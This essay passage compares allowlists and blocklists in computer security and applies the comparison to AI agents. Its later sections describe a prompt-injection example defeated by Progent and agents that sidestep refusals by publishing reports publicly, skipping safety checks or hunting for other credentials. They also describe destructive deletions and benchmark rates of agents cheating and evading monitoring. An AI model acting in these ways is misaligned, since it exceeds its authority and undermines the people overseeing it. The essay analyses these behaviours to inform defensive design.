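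The hardest choice in pruning is how long to wait before removing an unused permission. A permission that a company uses on one fixed day a year appears unused in about three-quarters of 90-day periods. A 13-month period would always include that day, but it would leave unneeded permissions in place for more than a year. No waiting period is long enough for some needs, such as restoring a system after a fire. Research summarised by Shen and colleagues treats the problem as a balance between leaving people with permissions they don't need and taking away ones they do.

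The cost of those errors varies widely. Suppose there is a one in four chance that someone will need an unused permission in the coming year. If a refusal costs $20 of an employee's time, removing the permission costs $5 on average. If an attacker who used it would cause $50,000 of damage, removal is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack that year is more than 1 in 10,000. But if the permission is for restoring backups and a refusal would cost $20,000 in lost business, removal costs $5,000 on average, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 10%.

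Pruning also produces false denials, and people respond to these by granting access. An administrator under pressure might replace a narrow permission with a broad one, leaving the list more permissive than before. A pruning system can reduce this risk by recording what it removes, so that the refusal message can name the deleted entry and include an option to restore it. The administrator then doesn't have to find the right permission by trial and error. The experiments on better messages suggest that this would work, though they didn't test it on pruned permissions.

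### Expiry dates and reviews

Administrators can set an expiry date when they grant an exception. If a contractor needs access to a database for a month, the administrator can grant it for 30 days, after which it ends without anyone having to remember to remove it. If the work takes longer, the contractor complains and gets an extension. Administrators can then tell from the complaints which old exceptions people still need.

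Expiry dates on exceptions work best when somebody knows roughly how long the need will last, but permanent needs then require repeated renewals. A company with 1,000 exceptions that each last 90 days has to consider about 4,000 renewals a year, or 16 every working day, and approvers may soon stop reading the requests. Software can renew a short-lived website certificate after checking that the applicant still controls the site, but it can't so easily check whether an accountant still needs a folder. A company could use short periods for temporary or dangerous access and longer ones for the rest.

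Periodic review requires less work but relies more on the reviewer. Approving everything is the easiest course, because a reviewer who removes a needed entry may soon get a complaint but will probably never hear about an unneeded entry that was kept. Reviewers are more likely to remove entries if each one has a named owner, a recorded reason and a date of last use, so that they can ask the owner to justify keeping it.

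Regular reviews can stop a list from growing indefinitely even if they miss many unneeded entries. In the company that adds 100 exceptions a year and needs each for two years, an annual review that removed half of the unneeded entries would keep the list at about 300 entries after each review, 100 of them unneeded. If each review removed only a tenth of the unneeded entries, the list would level off at about 1,100.

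The evidence that reviews achieve this in practice is weak. Wool hoped that new regulations requiring companies to manage and audit their firewalls would improve the rules, but he found serious errors were still alarmingly common. Some of those regulations were very new when he collected his data. He also used a different list of errors than in his earlier study, so we can't tell from the two studies how much changed. The Australian government's annual reviews of application control rules don't settle the question either, because the published results don't include the number of entries removed.

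## Administrators and users who switch controls off

An exception permits one more kind of request and leaves the rest of the policy in force, while switching the control off permits everything, including requests that nobody complained about. Switching it off is quicker because it takes one command, whereas an administrator writing a narrow exception has to find out which rule refused the request. Some of the websites that gave up on content policies switched them off entirely, and many people who run Linux have done the same with its controls.

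### Labels, rules and modes in SELinux

SELinux is a mandatory access control system for Linux. According to LineageOS's *Working with SELinux on Android*, the American National Security Agency developed it originally. It gives every process and file a label, called a type, and the type of a process is also known as its domain. Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*, explain that a process can use a file only if the policy contains a rule of this form:

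`allow domain type : class permissions`

The class is the kind of object, such as a file or a socket. One rule might let processes in the web server's domain read files labelled as web pages. If no rule lets them read files labelled as private documents, an attacker who takes over the web server can't read those documents, even if the server runs with full administrative rights.

Labels are easy to overlook. If an administrator writes a web page in a home folder and then moves it to the web server's folder, the file normally keeps its old label. Its ordinary permissions look right, but the server still can't read it.

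AppArmor, another mandatory access control system for Linux, identifies files by their paths instead. It also has a learning mode, which records what a program does and proposes rules to match.

SELinux runs in either enforcing mode, where it refuses whatever the policy doesn't allow, or permissive mode, where it lets those requests through but logs them, like an allowlist in audit mode. An administrator can also make a single domain permissive and keep the rest of the computer in enforcing mode, so that accommodating one troublesome program doesn't remove protection from the others.

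The third option is to disable SELinux altogether. Red Hat's *Why you should set SELinux to Permissive mode rather than disabled* points out that this also stops the logging, so the administrator can't find out what the policy would have refused. Turning SELinux back on takes longer than turning it off. Kreuter (2008) noted in *SELinux smolt stats* that the computer has to scan its entire file system when someone enables SELinux for the first time.

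### Why guides said to turn it off

Red Hat's version of Linux comes with SELinux switched on in enforcing mode. Its ready-made policy suits a standard installation, but few servers keep a standard installation for long. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) summarises a guideline in which Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency concluded that applying SELinux to a web server takes a lot of work. Administrators have to study what their applications need, then analyse and change the standard policy or write a new one.

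Installation guides often told readers to disable SELinux first. A guide's author can't know how each reader's files are labelled, but can be sure the instructions will work with SELinux off. Disabling it also saves the author from answering questions about unexplained access denials, but the reader is the one harmed if an attacker later breaks in.

In *Removing run-time disabling for SELinux in Fedora*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, jmclnx (2020) describes spending more than three days trying to get a single service past SELinux and failing. Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* criticizes audit2allow, a tool that turns logged refusals into new rules, because users install the rules without being able to judge what they permit. In the article's example, a system update six months later changes the standard policy so that it conflicts with these rules, and the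 user no longer knows what they did or how to remove the rules.

Switching a control off can also perpetuate the problems that led people to do so. In a 2010 discussion among Fedora developers, one guessed that many experienced developers disabled SELinux because of past trouble, and called the situation a catch-22. Developers who have SELinux off don't notice when it breaks their own software, so their users run into the refusals and switch it off too. Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied that anyone who maintains a Fedora package without testing it in enforcing mode isn't doing a good job.

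### How many people have it off

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many people switch controls off. *SELinux smolt stats* (Morris, 2008) reports that 94% of the Fedora 8 machines in Fedora's voluntary survey of its users' computers had SELinux enabled. In February 2008, the survey's overall figures appeared to show SELinux disabled on 53.3% of 347,347 machines, but that total included versions before Fedora 8, which hadn't reported their SELinux status.

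Some of the computers counted in the 94% may only have been logging, because "enabled" didn't mean enforcing, as Morris confirmed. The survey also wasn't a random sample. By July 2010 the reported share was 68.9%. Sundaram quoted that figure to a colleague who had written that nobody he knew enabled SELinux, but warned that the data had gaps.

Personal impressions like that one are common, but they conflict. In a comment in *LSM stacking and the future*, indolering (2020) wrote that every Fedora or Red Hat user someone knew had SELinux off, and that no recent reliable statistics could be found. Peltier (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, ran nearly all his servers in enforcing mode but left SELinux off on desktops because it was very difficult to manage in his research environment. The old figures show that disabling was less universal than its critics believed, but not how common it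 is today.

### Thirty-nine people and a malicious Tetris

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) tested how well people could write policies with SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM. In FBAC-LSM, the user picks descriptions of what a program is for, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and the software works out most of the detailed rules. One of the researchers had created FBAC-LSM, but they didn't tell the participants.

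The analysis covered 39 people, mostly information technology students and members of a Linux group and a security association. Each used all three systems, in random order, to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had altered to behave like malware, for example by trying to read the computer's password file.

A policy is useful only if it is in force and the program still works. The table combines both conditions for Opera, leaving out virtual machines that the researchers couldn't test.

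| System | Had an enforced policy | Opera also ran | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | 7 of 31 | 3 | 10% |
| AppArmor | 25 of 38 | 14 | 37% |
| FBAC-LSM | 35 of 39 | 34 | 87% |

The 10% probably makes SELinux look better than it should, since seven of the machines left out had frozen at startup, apparently because of rules the participants had written. With AppArmor, another ten people wrote a policy for Opera but didn't enforce it, and the researchers thought many of them didn't realise this.

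AppArmor did badly against the malicious game for a different reason. Its tool watched the program run, then asked the user to approve or refuse each action it had taken. These included harmful actions as well as harmless ones, because the game had already done both. Among participants who enforced a policy, 74% let the game read the password file, and 47% let it add itself to the programs that start at login. Some people clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious.

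Participants also rated each system on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. SELinux averaged 35, AppArmor 55 and FBAC-LSM 70. Schreuders and colleagues mention that Polaris, Hewlett-Packard's attempt to apply the principle of least authority to Windows, averaged 44 in an earlier study with ten participants, although its designers had put usability first.

The comparison with FBAC-LSM needs some caution because FBAC-LSM's creator helped design the test. The task was also harder than those most Linux users face, because distributions supply policies for common services. It resembles the situation of an administrator running an unusual program, which is when people are most tempted to turn SELinux off.

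### Android's enforced policy

Android also uses SELinux, though almost none of its users know it is there. Google introduced it in stages, running it in permissive mode in Android 4.3 and enforcing it for a few crucial system processes in 4.4. Version 5.0 extended enforcement to everything, covering more than 60 domains, according to the Android Open Source Project. The early stages gave developers time to find and fix refusals before they affected customers.

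The Android Open Source Project's current compatibility rules require every SELinux domain to be in enforcing mode and forbid manufacturers from letting users or app developers configure SELinux. Test versions of Android for developers have a command that turns enforcement off. To turn it off on an ordinary phone, an owner would generally have to unlock the bootloader and install a modified system, if the manufacturer permits that.

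Google could do this because it writes the main policy once for a base system that is much the same on every phone. Three days of work at Google can therefore protect more than a billion phones, rather than the one company server an administrator would protect in that time. The base system is also simpler than a desktop. Reshetova and colleagues counted 4,096 allow rules in Google's standard policy for Android 5.0 and 102,645 in Fedora's.

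Google could also make other companies cooperate. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that a manufacturer can't sell a device as Android unless it passes compatibility tests, which cover security. App developers therefore meet the same enforced policy on every certified phone. If an app breaks under that policy, the developer has to fix the app, because telling customers to disable SELinux isn't practical. This avoids the catch-22 that Fedora's developers described.

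Phone makers couldn't switch SELinux off, but some of them loosened it, probably with the help of audit2allow. They add their own drivers and services, which need new rules, and in 2015 they had little experience of writing rules and had products to ship. Reshetova and colleagues examined the policies of eight phones. The LG G3 had 15,921 allow rules, nearly four times as many as Google's standard policy. Its domain for system apps, which included a preinstalled antivirus program, had over 900 rules, compared with 46 in Google's.

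In an example from the Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux*, a tool responds to one refusal by proposing a rule that would let a storage process write to the kernel's memory. Google guards against such mistakes with "neverallow" rules, a blocklist of permissions that no policy's allowlist may include. If a manufacturer adds a conflicting rule, the policy won't compile. Since Android 5.1, manufacturers haven't been allowed to change Google's neverallow rules.

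### Administrator rights for everyone

Organisations can also give up a control in advance by making all employees administrators of their own computers. Any malware an employee runs can then change the settings meant to contain it.

In a survey by two administrators at the University of Virginia, about 30% of respondents said their institutions automatically gave all employees administrator rights. The share was the same in 2017 and 2022, according to EdScoop's *Universities still granting admin privileges to all employees, survey finds*. The 59 respondents belonged to a support group run by Educause, an association for university technology staff. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could have been some 12 percentage points higher or lower, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate change over the five years.

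More institutions were moving towards granting the rights only on request, and the share planning stricter rules rose from under 20% to 30%. But many administrators expected users, especially faculty, to resist. The survey report called the problem "cultural rather than technological" and argued that new tools wouldn't help without a policy change and support from leadership.

A professor who loses administrator rights may have to wait for the support desk before installing a program for tomorrow's class. If the professor's computer spreads malware, the university pays for most of the damage. One business school uses a program called Make Me Admin, which gives users administrator rights for a short time when they ask. The professor can install the program in a minute or two, and malware that arrives the next day doesn't automatically get the same rights.

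### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) describe how such burdens add up. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies, and found that people weigh the trouble they expect from complying against the benefits they expect. People accept a certain amount of trouble for the sake of security, but comply less once the total exceeds a limit, which the researchers call the compliance budget.

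Suppose an employee will tolerate ten minutes of security chores a day and already spends nine, four on logging in and five on encrypting files for customers. The company then adds a check that takes three minutes. The total is now twelve, so the employee stops encrypting files, because that saves the most time. If encryption protected the company more than the new check does, the company is now less secure, even though the check looked worthwhile by itself. Nobody has measured the actual limit in minutes, and it presumably varies with the person and the day. But because there is a limit, a security department can't judge a control without knowing what else the department asks of the same people.

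Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*. They analysed interviews with 126 employees and traced their non-compliance to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. People who manage controls may also have to work around them. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to files or buildings. Their systems couldn't fully express some of the policies they wanted, which led to cumbersome workarounds.

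### Careless people or costly controls

People may switch controls off because they are careless or ignorant. If so, the same people should neglect whatever control they are given, experts should do much better than novices, and training or discipline should be the remedy. Alternatively, they may switch a control off because it causes more trouble than it is worth to them. In that case, the same person should keep a control that causes little trouble and drop one that causes a lot, and the remedy is to make the control less troublesome.

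Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. In the usability experiment, the success rate with Opera rose from 10% to 87% when much the same people used a different tool, and expertise didn't reliably protect participants from the malicious game. Peltier kept SELinux on only where it was manageable. In the Fedora 8 figures, most people left it enabled when that was the default and took no effort.

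None of this evidence is conclusive. The experiment measured whether people could write a policy, not whether they would switch one off under pressure at work. Interviews depend on people's own explanations, and an employee who has broken a rule has a reason to blame it. The participants who clicked "Allow" without reading showed that carelessness also plays some part, although the tool had asked them a long series of questions that few could answer.

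A control can cost more than it is worth to the whole organisation. If SELinux takes three days of an administrator's time to set up, at a cost of $1,440, and lowers the yearly chance of a $50,000 break-in by one percentage point, it saves $500 a year on average and takes nearly three years to pay for itself. Switching SELinux off would be a reasonable decision on a server due for replacement next year. Leaving it on would clearly be better if the setup took an hour or the supplier had already done it.

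Fitting policies to applications may soon take less work. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) reports that operators still often disable or bypass SELinux and AppArmor policies instead of adapting them, and proposes that AI agents watch each application and write a policy to fit. If the effort is the main obstacle, many more administrators will then probably leave these systems on. But an agent that learns the rules by watching a program has the same problem as people who used AppArmor's learning mode. If the program is already misbehaving, the agent has to recognise which of its actions to refuse.

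## What the comparison with AI systems supports

Some writers on AI safety argue that people should control AI systems with an allowlist instead of a blocklist. The argument has three steps:

1. Default-deny works better than default-allow against adversaries, because they look for whatever a blocklist leaves out.
2. An AI system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will also find what a blocklist leaves out, even if nobody designed it to do harm.
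3. People should therefore hold such a system to a list of permitted actions.

Experience in computer security supports the first step only under some conditions. Default-deny works well on machines that run few programs and in form fields with a simple format, but much worse with free text and on office computers whose software keeps changing.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the second and third steps of the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose designers tell an AI to make people happy, and it finds that giving them heroin works best. The designers add a penalty for heroin. The AI may then choose another drug with much the same effect, because it is the closest option to heroin that the penalty doesn't cover. If the designers penalize that drug too, the AI moves to a third.

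Yudkowsky expects this pattern when three conditions hold: the AI is searching for means to an end, its world is too complicated for anyone to list every similar option, and its designers can't fully define what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none is equivalent to it. Chess is too large to check this way, but it fails the third condition. A designer can define a win exactly, so the program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

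Yudkowsky concludes that AIs should choose among strategies that people have whitelisted, rather than among all conceivable strategies except those on a blacklist. His argument is about penalties built into an AI's goals, whereas a firewall or sandbox blocks a request without changing the goal behind it. In both cases, a search for another way to reach the goal can follow.

Alex Turner proposed a design of this kind in *Worrying about the Vase*. The AI tracks the objects around it and receives a penalty for any change to them that isn't on a whitelist. A cleaning robot would avoid breaking a vase even if nobody had thought to forbid it. One reader replied that the approach might help with cleaning robots but not obviously with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

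### What coding agents may do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A program placed between the model and its tools can check every call, which provides the complete mediation that any default rule needs.

Coding agents, which write and run software, have the best-documented controls. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can write deny, ask and allow rules, which the program checks in that order. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user's chosen mode determines what happens to actions that no rule covers. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about most of them. Another mode, which travis.media's *Claude Code Permission Modes* recommends for unattended work, refuses them without asking.

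Claude Code enforces these rules itself, whereas an instruction such as "don't push code" only influences what the model tries. Deny rules match the text of a command, so, like other blocklists, they can miss variants. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses a push with an option before the word "push". Anthropic warns that a deny rule isn't a security boundary around a program, and recommends a sandbox for that.

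The sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and every process they start. Its defaults, as Anthropic documents them, are mixed:

| Situation | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| A command changes a file outside the project folder | The sandbox refuses |
| A command reads a file elsewhere on the computer | The sandbox permits it, except in listed folders |
| A command connects to an unlisted domain | The sandbox blocks it until the user agrees |
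| The sandbox can't start | Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it |

The last row means that the sandbox fails open unless an administrator changes a setting.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has no network access by default when it can edit files in a workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the rules for domains as "allowlist-first", with deny rules overriding allow rules. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*.

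Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier, itself a language model, decides whether to block an action instead of the user. Some actions, such as reading files and editing the project, skip this check. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, but also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Auto mode is hard to label as either default-deny or default-allow because most of the difficult decisions depend on a model's judgement and not on a list.

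### Two designs based on least authority

Researchers have also designed controls against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first rule, which permits only a search for that email. Progent blocks any call that no rule permits.
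2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes rules that permit reading emails and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. This takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but no rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call.
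5. The agent posts the summary.

Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to distinguish policy changes that add permissions from those that only reduce them. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). An attacker who fools the model can still get it to propose a dangerous permission, but the model can't grant that permission without approval.

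Shi and colleagues measured how often prompt injections succeeded on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB:

| Test | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o as the agent | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| The same, with the first rules never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, GPT-4o as the agent | 70.3% | 3.9% |

They report that agents still completed about as many of their ordinary tasks, though some models completed slightly fewer. The main tests imitated a careless user by approving every request for more permissions, so the figures don't depend on careful review. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when people did review the rules.

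CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this label as a capability that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A malicious email can change a value, such as an address, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy can also block private data from being sent to an address that came from an email.

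*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a modest drop in the number of tasks completed. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

### The same action with different effects

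An allowlist can identify a program exactly by its file's hash. Safe actions have no equivalent identifier, because the same command can be helpful in one place and destructive in another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free space in a cache shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The same command would have been correct if that team had finished with the file.

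A partial reply is that files were also hard to classify as safe or unsafe. A hash identifies a program but not what someone will do with it, and a legitimate remote-control tool is useful to both support staff and thieves. Security engineers dealt with this by restricting what a program can access, and the same method works for agents. Progent's rule lets the agent post only to one named person. Claude Code's classifier checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything to it, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

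A rule works when it depends on a fact that a program can look up. If the cache recorded which files were in use, a rule could protect them. Nobody can write such a rule for "delete only what the team won't miss", but the owner could make mistakes easier to undo, for example by keeping deleted files for a week.

### A trusted program that follows instructions

Companies want the agents they install to run, so an agent is more like PowerShell on an office allowlist, or the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file, than like malware. Approving an agent determines very little about what it will do.

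Users make this worse with broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that let an interpreter such as Python run anything, which amounts to the same permission, at another 43%. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

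The comparison with malware is therefore wrong, but this doesn't weaken the case for default-deny, because least authority is a security remedy that fits the problem better. CaMeL is close to Hardy's solution for the compiler. It attaches to each value a record of where that value came from, which makes it harder for the agent to use the owner's rights on an attacker's behalf.

Hardy's compiler, however, went wrong because a customer gave it a misleading file name. Prompt injection is only one of four reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may also misjudge the consequences, take more initiative than the user wanted, or pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. In one real case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning lines of work in a shared code store, and the agent deleted copies on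 the server that the user may have wanted to keep. CaMeL's separation of plans from data doesn't help when the plan itself is wrong. A narrow rule could help, but a model that writes the rule from the same vague request may make the same mistake.

### An opponent that responds to refusals

Most malware authors want to infect as many computers as possible and don't study any one company's allowlist. An allowlist's success rate against ordinary malware may therefore overstate how well it would stop an opponent that tries to get around the particular policy it faces.

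An agent does respond to the policy. When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason and a prompt to try other tools or arguments, which is usually what the user would want. Sometimes the substitute is worse than the original action. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. A third got a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different task. No attacker was involved in these cases, and the agents did roughly what Yudkowsky predicted.

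An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get past a policy that leaves a gap. Suppose there are 200 ways to reach a forbidden result and the policy blocks 199 of them. A single attempt chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, while an agent that keeps trying different ways is certain to succeed eventually. If the control stops the agent after three refusals, the chance is 1.5%. Claude Code's auto mode has a limit of this kind and goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

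Current agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table adds figures from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

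| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The second step of the argument is therefore much more true of some current models than of others. Tests like these give agents an opportunity to cheat, so rates in ordinary work may differ. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severely misleading claims of success in about 2%.

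*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when models were given a list of prohibited behaviours, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% and partly shifted to other methods.

Agents can also learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A limit on refusals in one session does little if the next agent can read about the attempt and build on it.

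On balance, an opponent that searches for weaknesses strengthens the case for default-deny over default-allow, just as a human attacker does. Both policies will probably do worse against such an opponent than their records against malware suggest. Defenders can also search for weaknesses. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw.

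### A judge as complicated as the agent

A reference monitor should be small enough to verify. A component that only looks up hashes meets this requirement, but a language model that judges another model's actions is too large to verify, so a system that relies on one loses one of the main advantages of default-deny.

Anthropic reported that an early version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by the company's own staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

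People did much worse in a later test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But Claude Code users also approve 97% of requests in real work, which suggests that many don't read them.

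The classifier should therefore be compared with the person it replaces as well as with an ideal monitor. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The two models could still make the same mistakes. Ten antivirus engines missed many of the same new files in 2007, and models with similar training may well have shared failures too. A company can limit the damage by putting the classifier inside a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as a sandbox with no network access.

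### Rules and exceptions from the AI itself

Unlike a firewall, an AI agent can request exceptions to its own restrictions. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may prompt the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt appears when the user wants the work finished, which is also when administrators tend to grant too much access. Each permanent approval adds to exception creep, and exceptions accumulate much faster than in a system where people have to notice a problem and file a complaint.

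In Progent, a model also writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the model's updates may relax the limits when a tool returns an attacker's text, and that writing the rules by hand is error-prone. The solver addresses the first problem well. The model can propose any rule, but the solver, a much simpler program, determines whether the rule adds permissions, and only those additions need a decision. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates added permissions.

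If a company's agents make 5,000 updates a day, six per cent is still 300 requests that someone has to consider, and attention fades quickly, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The company could refuse all additions automatically, but some tasks would then fail. It could also write fixed rules that no later approval can override. Progent supports such rules, and deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode.

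### Harm that nobody can undo

Companies can recover from most security failures. They restore backups, replace stolen keys and add the malware to a blocklist, and engineers have learned much of what they know about security from these failures. Someone who fears that an advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower people can't rely on learning from the first failure.

Most harm from today's agents is more ordinary. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 78.8% of the reports and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than about a misplaced file, so the true share of severe cases may be lower.

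For the small firm, where a false denial cost $20 and a false permission cost $50,000, refusing an unlisted request made sense if the chance of harm exceeded about 1 in 2,500. If a false permission could cost $50 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 2.5 billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so this threshold supports default-deny less strongly than it seems to. With a large enough loss, following the formula would also mean refusing every request, which would make the AI useless. The formula is therefore a poor guide to catastrophic risks unless people can show that most requests could not lead to catastrophe.

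High stakes also change what counts as a good test result. A control that stops 99% of attacks is excellent if each successful attack takes an afternoon to repair. But there is an even chance that at least one of 69 independent attempts will succeed. Neither Progent's 1.0% nor the classifier's 89% would be reassuring if a single failure could not be undone. For actions with irreversible consequences, the better lesson from security is to give the agent no access at all, so that safety does not depend on a rule or judge catching the attempt.

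A list of permitted tool calls can't fully limit an agent's authority, because that authority includes what the agent can get people to do. Progent doesn't address attacks that work through an agent's written answers. If an AI can only write text, but an engineer with full access follows its advice, the list restricts the AI much less than it seems to.

### Lessons that depend on a narrow task

Several lessons hold whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or looking for a way around the rules. The control has to sit outside the model, and every route to the outside world has to pass through it. A broad allowlist entry, such as one that permits every Python command, undoes the default. People who are asked to approve too many requests stop reading them. Someone has to decide in advance whether the agent keeps working when its sandbox fails. Applying these lessons doesn't require a complete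 list of good actions or an accurate theory of the AI's goals.

A complete list is possible only when the task is narrow. The agent that summarised emails needed only four rules, much as a cash machine needs only a few programs. An agent asked to "make the website faster" may need hundreds of commands that nobody can predict. In this it resembles a developer's laptop, where strict allowlisting has always worked badly. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, gave auto mode to all 550 employees and no longer depends on manually maintained command allowlists.

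The comparison therefore supports a weaker form of the argument's third step. For a narrow task, people can list the permitted actions and refuse the rest. For a broad task, they can still apply default-deny to what the agent can reach, such as folders, accounts and network destinations, but they have to leave many choices within those limits to the agent or to another judge. Nobody has defended a network against an AI much more capable than the people who set its limits, so security experience can't show that the limits would hold.
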